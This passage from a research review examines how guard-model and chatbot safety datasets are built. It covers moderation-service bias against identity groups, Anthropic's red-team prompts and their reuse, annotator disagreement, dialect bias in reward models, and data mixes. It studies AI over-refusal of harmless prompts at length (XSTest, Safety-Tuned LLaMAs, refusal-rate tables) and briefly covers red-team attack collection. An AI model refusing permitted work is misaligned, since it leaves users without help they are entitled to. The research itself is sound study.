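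Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services flag too much harmless text about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and miss too much hate aimed at disabled, Asian and Latino people. They also find that the services often miss implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people. The worst single result came from Google's service, which called 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people toxic, although 200 of the 400 were harmless.

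The ranking of groups is less stable across datasets for OpenAI's service. The researchers measured how reliably each service scored hateful texts above harmless ones, from 50% for guessing to 100% for perfect separation. OpenAI's score for LGBTQIA+ people was its lowest for any group on Civil Comments, at 72%, but its highest on HateXplain, at 95%. A developer could not use either dataset alone to predict which group's prompts the service would mislabel.

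The researchers also ran a more controlled test. In about 35,000 sentences, they replaced only the words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, then compared the scores. On average, "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while broader LGBTQ+ terms raised it by 0.05. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall, which is reassuring for WildGuardMix. However, an analysis of the service's false alarms on ToxiGen still found "gay" and "muslim" among the words that contributed most.

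HateXplain shows how such an association could arise. People gave the label "hate speech" to 85% of its sentences that contain the neutral identity words used in this test.

Even a modest false-alarm rate can produce many bad labels when harm is rare. Suppose a log contains 10,000 prompts about some group, of which 500 are harmful. At the error rates OpenAI's service had on SBIC, it would flag 233 harmful prompts and 855 harmless ones, so 79% of the prompts labelled "harmful" would be harmless. That share is probably too high for chatbot logs, since 84% of the flags on ToxicChat were correct. But few ToxicChat prompts are likely to concern groups, so the 84% may not hold for prompts that do.

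The type of false alarm can also vary with the group being discussed. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) tested one traditional moderation service and four aimed at generative AI. Overall, the services wrongly suppressed identity-related speech more often than other speech. They were more likely to flag text about disability as self-harm or a health matter, and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful. A developer who kept only the final verdict, "harmful", would not see this difference.

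### Language whose meaning depends on the speaker

Reclaimed slurs are especially hard to label because the same sentence can be friendly from one person and an attack from another. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) made 109 templates from tweets by non-binary users and filled them with different slurs. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether each sentence would be harmful if a member of the targeted group had written it, and whether it would be harmful if an outsider had.

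The researchers then tested five language models. On sentences that showed signs of an in-group author, none of the large language models had an F1 above 0.24. Telling the models who the author was and asking them to reason step by step helped only a little. These scores probably overstate how often models misjudge gender-queer users in general, because the researchers built the templates from tweets that Detoxify already rated as highly toxic.

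Asking members of the group doesn't always produce a clear answer either. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators judge 300 posts containing slurs against their own communities. Agreement ranged from only 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the slur, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the judgements annotators made when they imagined an outsider as the author. A service that receives only the text can't determine whether the author is an insider or an outsider, and a single label records just one of the two readings.

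### Does a guard model inherit its labeller's bias?

None of these audits examined how a service's labels affect a guard model trained on them, so the claim that WildGuard inherited biases from OpenAI's Moderation API is an inference from how both were built. Researchers could test it by having people relabel the logged prompts, training one copy of the guard model on the new labels and another on the API's, and comparing the two copies' errors for each group.

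The closest observation comes from *Policy Over Purpose*, in which Chance and Chang (2026) ran WildGuard itself on the same 300 posts. It flagged every reclaimed use of a slur as a harmful request, along with nearly all of the derogatory uses. Its accuracy was the lowest of all the systems they tested, which included OpenAI's current moderation service. Definitions of reclaimed language improved some systems' judgements, but WildGuard's input has no place for such definitions.

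This fits the idea that WildGuard relies on slurs as a shortcut, but it is poor evidence that the API's labels caused this. The API labelled only 1,888 of WildGuard's training prompts, and the thousands of synthetic items about hate speech are a more likely source. WildGuard was also trained to judge requests to a chatbot, and the posts were not such requests.

A model may also do better than the service that labelled its data. Zheng and colleagues took the 1,000 LMSYS messages that the Moderation API flagged most strongly in each of five categories, and added 1,000 ordinary messages. They had GPT-4 write an explanation for each label, then fine-tuned a small Vicuna model on the results. They tested it on 110 hand-labelled messages, chosen mainly because they were toxic but the API had missed them. Fine-tuning raised the model's F1 from 0.35 to 0.65, while a newer version of the API scored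 0.36.

So the API's blind spots did not simply carry over to the trained model. The model could use its earlier language training and GPT-4's explanations, and it was trained on the API's most confident flags, which are less likely to be wrong. The test was also designed to be difficult for the API. But it measured only missed harm, not false alarms for particular groups, where consistent labeling errors might be harder for a model to overcome.

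### What real prompts add

Logs are useful despite these problems because people write things that generators seldom do. WildChat includes misspelled requests such as "make a ceer model paragraph", questions that mix Chinese and English, and statements with no request. One user asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed, then asked for web code in the next message. Others asked loaded political questions, such as whether Putin was right to invade Ukraine. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) cites this variety as one of the log's strengths. A guard model trained only on tidy, single-purpose prompts may mistake a messy prompt for an evasive one or miss the harm in it.

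The two logs also differ from each other. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring them, shows a cluster of requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Chemistry questions are useful as harmless examples because many share words with requests about explosives or poisons.

Lin and colleagues tested the value of real prompts by training the same small classifier on different datasets. Its F1 on held-out ToxicChat prompts was 72.1% when trained on ToxicChat, 30.5% when trained on ToxiGen's machine-generated statements, and 42.7% when trained on a combination of six older datasets. The comparison favored ToxicChat because the test prompts came from the same source, and ToxiGen consists of statements rather than requests. The experiment therefore shows that older toxicity data transfers poorly to chatbot prompts, but it doesn't show that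 a person has to write the prompts. Rao and colleagues found that WildGuard did worse on ToxicChat without its in-the-wild data, even though there was little of it and its labels came from a weak classifier.

Developers could keep the real prompts and replace the labels. If they used a classifier to discard prompts that are almost certainly harmless, as Lin and colleagues did, they would need to read about 5,000 prompts to find 944 harmful ones. The rest would be thousands of harmless prompts that the classifier had scored as at least slightly suspicious, many of which could serve as contrastive benign examples.

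## Prompts and judgements from paid annotators

Developers can also pay people to write prompts, judge them, or do both. The writers determine which subjects and phrasings the dataset contains, and the judges determine which of those count as harmful.

### How Anthropic collected its prompts

Several safety datasets take their human-written prompts from one of two collections by Anthropic. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how the company paid people between November 2021 and June 2022 to attack its chatbots, a practice known as red teaming. Workers had to make the chatbot say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Anthropic gave them a few example topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one subject. At each turn the chatbot offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Anthropic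 deliberately left "harmful" undefined. The resulting collection contains 38,961 attacks.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the other collection, HH-RLHF. Its harmlessness half consists of similar attacks. For the helpfulness half, workers asked for help with any task that could be done in text and picked the more helpful reply. Their instructions were that the assistant should politely refuse "something highly inappropriate", and again the workers had to decide what that covered.

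The red team had 324 members, all in the United States. Most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 50 members wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, or about 620 each, compared with 28 each for everyone else. A model trained on this collection therefore learns mostly from the habits of those members.

Only 115 of the workers answered a demographic survey. Of these, 94 were white, 10 were Black, 3 were Asian and 1 was Hispanic. None was under 25, and about two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national rate. Ganguli and colleagues compare the white share with a census figure of 75.8% and call white workers slightly over-represented. But the census figure includes white Hispanic people, whereas the survey listed Hispanic as a separate answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Hispanic people, who make up nearly a fifth of Americans, were almost absent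 among respondents. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can tell whether the 50 busiest writers answered it or whether different groups wrote different attacks.

Bai and colleagues set the geographic limit partly to maintain quality. In spot checks, they found that conversations by Mechanical Turk workers from other countries were considerably worse, but they did not study this systematically.

When reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic, discrimination and hate speech were among the five most common, while self-harm and terrorism were much rarer. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that involved writing code, although the chatbots had been trained partly on Python.

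Pay also affected what people wrote. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so working faster raised their hourly pay. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for X that starts with the letter Y. Using 40 groups for X and 26 letters for Y would produce 1,040 prompts, all harmful and all containing an identity term. Ganguli and colleagues don't report how many attacks followed this template, but it could easily create the kind of imbalance that teaches a model to treat a group's name as a sign of harm.

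Anthropic did ask workers for some contrastive benign prompts, which would work against shortcuts. Partway through the project, Bai and colleagues suggested that their regular workers request help with tasks that only seem bad, such as rewriting an angry email full of curse words to make it friendly. The suggestion went to only about 30 workers, and the paper does not report how many prompts came from it.

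### One group's prompts in many datasets

Other developers reused these prompts because they were public, plentiful and written by people.

Inan, Upasani and colleagues used the first message of each red-team attack to train Meta's guard model in *Llama Guard* (2023). Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues took prompts from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF for *AEGIS* (2024), the predecessor of Aegis 2.0. *BeaverTails* (2023), which also drew on the red-team attacks, has more than 330,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs built from just over 16,000 prompts, so each prompt appears about 20 times with different answers. All 9,491 annotator-written prompts in WildGuardMix also come from Anthropic's two collections.

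| Dataset | What it took from Anthropic's workers | Who judged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 13,997 opening messages | Meta's in-house red team |
| Aegis | Prompts for about 26,500 items | 12 annotators in the United States |
| BeaverTails | Some of its 16,000 or so prompts | Human annotators |
| WildGuardMix | 9,491 prompts | GPT-4 |

A developer who merged all four datasets to get a wider range of human prompts would mostly get more prompts from the same few hundred people. If those people seldom wrote about some group except to insult it, every dataset in the table could have few prompts that mention the group without insulting it. A harmless question that none of them thought to ask, perhaps about a religious custom they had never come across, would be missing from all four.

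The judgements spread less directly than the prompts, because each team labelled the prompts again. Meta's red team labelled 48% of the opening messages unsafe. When Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the Aegis prompts for WildGuardMix, it labelled 64% of them harmful. Nvidia's annotators, who judged whole conversations, labelled about 48% of the Aegis items unsafe and another 13% "Needs Caution". The samples differ, so these percentages are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that GPT-4 labelled many doubtful cases harmful. Anthropic's workers influenced later datasets mainly through their choice of subjects for attacks.

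Reuse can also inflate test scores. Inan and colleagues randomly assigned three-quarters of their data to training and one-quarter to testing. If the writer of a test prompt has four other prompts in the dataset, the chance that at least one of them is in the training data is 1 − 0.25⁴, or 99.6%. Most of the attacks came from people who wrote hundreds, so test prompts almost never come from a writer who is absent from the training data. Anthropic's public files give each worker an anonymous number, so a developer could instead exclude all prompts by some workers from training and test on those.

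Both papers report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises a guard model's precision across all possible flagging thresholds. These scores are harder to interpret than they look because a perfect model scores 1, but a model that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of harmful prompts in the test.

| Test set | Source of prompts | Harmful share | Llama Guard | OpenAI's Moderation API |
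|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's own | Anthropic's workers | About 48% | 0.945 | 0.764 |
| Aegis | Anthropic's workers | 53% to 66% | 0.930 | 0.895 |
| ToxicChat | Real users | About 7% | 0.626 or 0.664 | 0.588 |

(The range for Aegis depends on whether "Needs Caution" counts as harmful. The two ToxicChat scores come from Inan and colleagues and from a rerun by Ghosh and colleagues.)

Llama Guard's drop from 0.945 to 0.626 exaggerates the effect of unfamiliar prompts, because guessing would score 0.48 on the first test and 0.07 on the last. Its lead over OpenAI's service is a fairer measure, at 0.181 on Llama Guard's own test but only 0.035 on Aegis and 0.038 to 0.076 on ToxicChat. If familiarity with the writers were the main advantage, Llama Guard should also have had a large lead on Aegis. Its lead on its own test therefore probably comes more from having learned Meta's definition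 of harm from Meta's labels. Familiar writers may still have helped, though, because large leads are harder to achieve near the top of the scale.

These tests don't measure performance on subjects that Anthropic's workers did not try. Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard on Aegis and BeaverTails, among other test sets. If a subject were missing from both WildGuard's training data and those test sets, the gap would not lower its scores on them.

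### What a majority vote removes

Developers usually ask several people to judge each item and keep the answer that most of them gave. Suppose that 10% of annotators speak a certain dialect and that 10% of those speakers find a particular prompt harmful. Of the other annotators, who misread the phrasing, 70% find it harmful. The probability that a randomly chosen annotator calls the prompt harmful is:

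0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64

A panel of three labels the prompt harmful if at least two members do, which has a probability of 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 + 0.64³, or about 70%. In 73% of panels (0.9³), nobody speaks the dialect. Hiring 25 annotators from the same pool instead raises the probability of a "harmful" label above 90%, although nine in ten speakers consider the prompt harmless. The final dataset records only the label "harmful", so a model trained on it can't learn that 36% of annotators disagreed, or who they were.

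Annotators often disagree about safety data. Nvidia's annotators agreed about 74% of the time, and the three annotators for the WildGuardMix test set probably split on about a third of the prompts. In a check of about 320 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers and its workers picked the same reply 63% of the time. Choosing between two replies at random would give about 50% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.26. Bai and colleagues suspect this sample was unusually difficult, but they also call the agreement poor.

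Google's DICES dataset preserves disagreement among raters instead of resolving it by majority vote. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues report that 123 people in the United States each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, for a total of 43,050 ratings. In a second part, 173 people from the United States and India rated 990 conversations, each of which received at least 60 ratings. With this many ratings, researchers can see when a conversation divides people 60 to 40. A panel of three would be unanimous about such a conversation 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), making it look uncontroversial.

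Even with 123 ratings, researchers can only roughly estimate what one group thinks of one conversation. If a fifth of the raters belong to the group, that is about 25 people, and an even split among them has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Researchers can see group differences more clearly by averaging over many conversations.

### Dialect and place in hate-speech labels

Much of the evidence on how judges' backgrounds affect labels comes from datasets of hateful posts, which researchers built before chatbots were common. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that signs of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used collections of tweets. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if the tweets were in that dialect or came from users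 who identified themselves as African American.

This correlation could arise even if the annotators made no mistakes, as long as the tweets collected in that dialect happened to be more offensive than the others. The researchers therefore showed annotators the same kind of tweets with and without a note about the dialect. Annotators who saw the note were significantly less likely to call the tweets offensive. The wording had not changed, so at least part of the original label came from how annotators read the dialect.

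In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues studied how annotators' beliefs relate to their toxicity ratings. In one of their two studies, 641 people rated 15 posts. Annotators who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A guard model trained on such annotators' labels could miss insults aimed at Black people and flag ordinary African American English. Screening annotators for general strictness would not prevent this, since the same people are lenient about one kind of post and strict about the other.

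Gender can add to the effect of dialect. Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, found that tweets in African American English, tweets in a masculine style, and tweets with both features were labeled hateful or offensive disproportionately often.

Geography is another source of skew. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed hate-speech datasets in eight languages and found that English still dominates, though less each year. Using location data from tweets in English, Arabic and Spanish, they also found that a few countries supplied far more of each language's data than their share of its speakers or social media users would justify. For English, these were mainly the United States and the United Kingdom. A large English dataset can therefore contain little about the insults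 and group tensions of Nigeria or India.

All four studies concern posts and classifiers, so they measure labels and false alarms, not a chatbot's refusals.

### Reward models and African American Language

In RLHF, annotators' judgements reach a chat model through the reward model. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language (AAL), another name for the dialect that Sap and colleagues studied. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and translated them from mainstream English into AAL using rules for grammar and spelling. A reward model is accurate on an example if it scores the preferred response higher.

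Accuracy was lower in the dialect for every model, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one example, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English the reward model favoured the refusal, but in the translated version it favoured a response that supplied a PIN. A chat model trained on the second score would learn to refuse less often.

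The researchers also compared the scores for the same text in both varieties. All 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, which is a moderate to large gap. But in 2,365 pairs where people had written both versions, only six models scored mainstream English higher. Nine scored African American Language significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference.

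The second result weakens the claim that reward models give text lower scores simply because it is in the dialect. Speakers who checked some of the translation rules rated the output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so awkward phrasing may have lowered the scores. It could also explain the lower accuracy, since that test used the same translations. The human-written comparison is also flawed, because the researchers had no prompts for these texts and gave the reward models an empty one. The safest conclusion is that many reward models score rule-translated dialect less reliably. How they score dialect written by people is still unclear.

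These models' training data may not be to blame either, because the language models they were built on had probably seen very little of the dialect before any annotator was involved. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 large text collections used for pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training. In one collection, an automatic detector classified 0.007% of documents as African American Language. Even that figure is probably too high, since native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the flagged documents they checked from another collection.

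Filters make the shortage worse, and replacing every biased annotator would not restore the text that was filtered out. In the C4 collection, a list of banned words removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that the detector had classified as African American Language. (These percentages come from comparing the counts for the two versions of C4.)

A lower score for a dialect does not necessarily lead to more refusals, either. Haq and Saldías found that Gemma almost never refused when the instruction was in African American English, and that its answers were less sanitised than those to instructions in standard English. Their test used a single rewritten instruction, so it is weak evidence about real conversations. Still, this result and the PIN example suggest that speakers of the dialect may sometimes get too few refusals rather than too many.

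### Is disagreement just error?

Some disagreement between annotators comes from mistakes. Annotators who earn more by working faster make errors, and some questions require knowledge they lack. Ganguli and colleagues, for example, were not sure that their workers could tell whether a chatbot's instructions for making methamphetamine would work. Majority voting is the right remedy for such mistakes. If each of three annotators is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time.

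The calculation holds only if annotators make mistakes independently. Careless mistakes should not correlate with an annotator's politics or depend on whether a note explains the dialect, but the judgements in the two studies by Sap's group did. If most annotators share an error, a majority vote keeps it and makes the label look more certain.

*Data Caricatures* helps to separate carelessness from differences of opinion as causes of disagreement between annotators. Three native speakers of African American Language, all trained in linguistics, answered questions about the same kind of text. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.75 on whether a text had features of the dialect and 0.62 on whether a native speaker seemed to have written it. It fell to 0.19 on whether a language model should produce such text, and to −0.02, no better than chance, on whether the text was a harmful stereotype. Carelessness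 would have lowered agreement on all four questions, but these annotators disagreed mainly on the two that involved values.

They also belonged to the same group, like the annotators in the study by Chance and colleagues who disagreed about slurs against their own communities. A dataset that replaced the majority judgement of all annotators with the majority judgement of each group would still hide real differences within the groups.

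Removing annotators who often disagree with their colleagues also risks losing examples on the subjects where harmful and harmless requests are hardest to tell apart. Bai and colleagues tried having workers rate one another's conversations and found that those who often chose difficult topics got lower agreement scores.

### What keeping every label can and can't do

A developer can store every annotator's answer and train a guard model to predict the share of annotators who consider a prompt harmful. For the dialect prompt in the earlier example, the target would be 0.64 instead of "harmful". The guard model could then block only what nearly everyone considers harmful and send doubtful cases for review.

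Nvidia's "Needs Caution" category is a simpler way of preserving doubt. Ghosh and colleagues used it to compare two versions of Llama Guard, both trained further on the same Aegis data. They counted the doubtful items as unsafe for the "defensive" version and as safe for the "permissive" one.

| Test set | Defensive: AUPRC | Permissive: AUPRC | Defensive: F1 | Permissive: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
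| Aegis | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| ToxicChat | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| OpenAI's moderation test | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

AUPRC depends only on how a model ranks the prompts from least to most suspicious, and the two versions ranked them almost equally well. F1 also depends on the threshold above which the model flags a prompt, and the two versions' F1 scores differed. The labels for doubtful items had therefore changed the threshold far more than the model's ability to recognise harm. The defensive version is the guard model that led a chat system to refuse 16% of benign adversarial prompts in the test by Rao and colleagues. If the developers had kept the doubtful cases separate in the final model, whoever deployed it could have chosen the threshold.

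Even after keeping every label, the developer still has to set that threshold and decide whose judgement counts for more when dialect speakers and other annotators disagree about a prompt. A target of 0.64 also weights each group by its share of the annotators. In the example, dialect speakers supply only 10% of the answers, so their near-unanimous view lowers the target only from 0.70 to 0.64. To give them more weight, the developer would need to know which answers were theirs, and the link between annotators and their answers is easily lost, as it was in Anthropic's anonymous survey.

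Collecting many ratings per conversation is also expensive. DICES has 43,050 ratings for 350 conversations, about half as many as Nvidia collected for more than 26,000 items. On a fixed budget, a developer who collects more ratings per prompt can cover fewer prompts. One compromise is to start with three annotators and add more only where they disagree, though this would miss prompts that a panel without any dialect speakers unanimously misread.

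Stored labels also cannot represent people who were never asked, or supply prompts that nobody wrote. If Anthropic's red team had almost no Hispanic members, asking a hundred Hispanic annotators to judge its prompts would improve the labels, but only new writers could add the harmless questions that Hispanic users might ask.

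## How the balance of examples changes refusals

Researchers can test how the balance of examples affects refusals by changing the proportions in the training mix and retraining the model. This evidence is more direct than most of the evidence about where prompts come from, which relies heavily on comparing finished models.

### Leaving out one source at a time

Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard four times, each time leaving out one part of WildGuardMix. The table shows F1 scores, as percentages, for detecting harmful prompts.

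| Training data | Five public tests (average) | WildGuardMix test, adversarial prompts | WildGuardMix test, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86.1 | 85.5 | 88.9 |
| Without synthetic adversarial prompts | 84.6 | 77.1 | 84.4 |
| Without synthetic vanilla prompts | 83.6 | 85.7 | 89.8 |
| Without in-the-wild prompts | 83.9 | 84.6 | 88.7 |
| Without annotator-written prompts | 84.8 | 84.5 | 86.8 |

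The in-the-wild prompts are only 2.2% of the training items, but removing them lowered F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points, from 70.8 to about 60.5. ToxicChat is one of the five public tests, so this drop alone lowered their average by about 2.1 points. The average fell by 2.2 points, so scores on the other four tests barely changed overall.

On the WildGuardMix test, the score fell by 0.2 points, or about four of its 1,756 prompts. That test is entirely synthetic, so the in-the-wild prompts removed from training were unlike any in the test. Even a test with the same mix as the training set would have shown little of the damage. If 2.2% of its prompts came from real users, a ten-point loss on those prompts would lower the overall score by only about 0.2 points.

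F1 also doesn't show whether over-refusal increased. Suppose that 71 of 1,000 prompts are toxic, as in ToxicChat, and that a guard model catches 53 of them and wrongly flags 26 harmless prompts. Its F1 is about 0.71, close to WildGuard's. F1 would fall to about 0.60 if the model caught only 42 toxic prompts, and to about 0.61 if it still caught 53 but wrongly flagged 51 harmless ones. Rao and colleagues report only F1, so the ten lost points could come from missed harm, over-refusal or both.

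Removing the synthetic vanilla prompts gave the best score on the WildGuardMix test and the worst average on the public tests. A developer who relied on WildGuardMix alone would have discarded useful data. The rise on WildGuardMix, from 88.9 to 89.8, amounts to about 16 prompts and could be due to chance. If it is real, it is possibly because 73% of the synthetic vanilla prompts are harmful, so a model trained without them may be less likely to flag direct requests. Checking this would require the false-positive rate of each version.

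Removing the annotator-written data lowered the average F1 for harmful responses on public tests from 82.4 to 76.4, even though that data contains no responses. One of those tests, BeaverTails, is partly built on prompts from the same Anthropic workers, so some of the drop may come from losing familiarity with the subjects those workers wrote about.

These experiments change the size of the dataset along with its balance, but size alone can't explain the results. There are about 31,500 synthetic vanilla prompts and 1,888 in-the-wild prompts, yet removing either set lowered the public average by about the same amount. The rarer in-the-wild prompts evidently contributed far more per item. The experiments don't show which proportion is best, because each source was either fully present or absent.

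### How much safety data is enough

The idea that unbalanced safety data causes over-refusal became prominent in 2023 through *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues). The researchers wrote 250 harmless prompts, in ten types that Rao and colleagues later copied, and 200 harmful counterparts that differ by only a few words. They read every response themselves and counted partial refusals, such as a reply that calls killing time unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time.

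| Model | Harmless prompts fully refused | Harmless prompts partly refused | Harmful prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

With its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 prompts that put an alarming act in a safe setting, such as killing someone in a video game. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model relies too much on particular words. They suggest that words like "killing" may have appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety data. They could not check this because Meta had not published the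 data.

Their own results also show that finished models are poor evidence for this explanation, because a system prompt can change how often a model refuses without any change to its training examples. Adding one raised Llama 2's full refusals from 14% to 38%.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, varied the number of safety examples in the training data. They took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-team attacks, rewrote them as instructions and had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of which were refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 from Alpaca, a general-purpose collection of machine-generated instructions and answers, and trained three models on each mix. The results were similar for all three, and the figures below are for LLaMA 7B.

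With no safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2% to 5% of the training mix) reduced it substantially. With 2,000 (9% of the mix), the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest.

Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the problem. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate was 30.2% without safety examples and 33.0% with 2,000, so a developer who checked only such scores would have concluded that the extra safety data did no harm.

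A model can over-refuse even when 91% of its training examples are harmless. In an invented example, "kill" appears in 2% of the safety examples but in only 2 of the 20,000 general ones. With 100 safety examples, the word appears in two harmful prompts and two harmless ones, so half of the prompts containing it are harmful. With 2,000, it appears in 40 harmful prompts and still only two harmless ones, so 95% are harmful. As with "exploit" in the earlier example, harmless prompts that lack the word do little to offset this association.

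Bianchi and colleagues suggest a similar cause, that their mix had too few examples like those in XSTest, but they did not test this by adding more. Their over-refusal figure is also imprecise, because a rate of 50% on 50 prompts has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

They also found that a model trained on harmful prompts phrased as questions complied with harmful commands more often than one trained on the same prompts rewritten as commands. Training on an even mix of questions and commands also produced relatively safe responses. A dataset with the right number of harmful prompts can therefore still teach a model to refuse mainly requests phrased in one way.

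Newer work suggests that a guard model needs far fewer examples than WildGuardMix contains. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 explain the label of each WildGuardMix item. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to write an explanation before each verdict. Average F1 across their safety tests was 0.841 with the full dataset and 0.842 with 5,000 randomly chosen items.

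They also report an F1 of 0.828 with only 500 items, but this model trained for 50 passes through its examples instead of the usual five. With five passes, four random sets of 500 averaged 0.746. Fifty passes through 500 items and five passes through 5,000 both give the model 25,000 examples, so shorter training caused most of the drop in F1 that seemed to come from using a small dataset.

These results are compatible with the large effect of removing real prompts, because Sreedhar and colleagues changed the amount of data but kept its balance. A random sample shrinks every source by the same factor, so 5,000 items would still include about 110 in-the-wild prompts. However, the study's F1 scores do not show whether the smaller datasets led to more false alarms.

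The researchers also tried shifting the balance towards difficult examples. A trained guard model classified each item four times and was right all four times for 85% of them. The researchers then added extra copies of the items it got right only two or three times and trained the model again, which raised F1 from 0.841 to 0.848. The gain is small, perhaps because some of the difficult items are mislabelled.

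### Harmless examples that match the harmful ones

Xue and colleagues tested more directly whether the kind of harmless data matters more than the amount. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harm. If GPT-4o refused to answer the rewritten prompt, they repeated the process.

The researchers also made three looser versions of each rewritten prompt. The loosest version of the prompt about legally opening a filing cabinet to fetch documents asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

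They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model that had no safety training, either on refusals alone (α = 1 in the weighted loss) or on both refusals and general harmless examples (α = 0.2). The table shows how often the model refused the rewritten prompts, all of which are harmless.

| Prompts | Before fine-tuning | Refusals only (α = 1) | With general harmless data (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten without the harm | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
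| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| One detail may be dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Any details may be dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column is weak evidence for refusal triggers, because a model trained only to refuse will refuse nearly anything. The last column is more informative. The model refused less often as the prompts became less similar in wording and content to the harmful training examples, as the theory predicts. But even the least similar prompts were derived from those examples, so the table does not show how far the effect extends.

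The earlier comparison of about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 built from the triggers used this Llama 3 model and took the general examples from Alpaca. Xue and colleagues repeated it on a Qwen 2.5 model and with two other training methods. In the "prefilled" method, each training reply begins with a few compliant words and then refuses, so that the model learns to stop even after it has started to comply. In the reinforcement learning method, an automatic rule rewards safe responses.

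Each cell below gives three percentages: before safety training, after training with Alpaca, and after training with the matched examples. The first five rows show refusals of harmless prompts, and the last shows how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Test | Llama 3, fine-tuned | Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned | Llama 2, prefilled | Llama 3, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (general requests) | 5.0 / 57.2 / 21.1 | 3.3 / 43.3 / 15.0 | 7.8 / 33.3 / 12.2 | 5.0 / 6.7 / 4.4 |
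| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10 / 96 / 56 | 6 / 90 / 75 | 56 / 92 / 39 | 10 / 67 / 18 |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 0 / 95.8 / 1.0 | 0 / 30.4 / 0 | 0.2 / 51.2 / 1.0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| SQL-1K (database code) | 0.8 / 99.1 / 5.4 | 0 / 74.1 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 10.2 / 3.4 | 0.8 / 2.1 / 1.3 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8 / 99.9 / 59.2 | 10.4 / 99.6 / 51.6 | 4.9 / 99.9 / 55.3 | 16.8 / 98.5 / 57.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 85.7 / 1.4 / 8.0 | 90.7 / 0.5 / 4.9 | 47.6 / 18.2 / 25.1 | 85.7 / 8.2 / 25.3 |

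The matched examples led to fewer refusals than Alpaca in 19 of the 20 comparisons and tied with it at zero in the other. The largest improvement was on mathematics, where the fine-tuned Llama 3 model's refusal rate fell from 95.75% to 0.99%.

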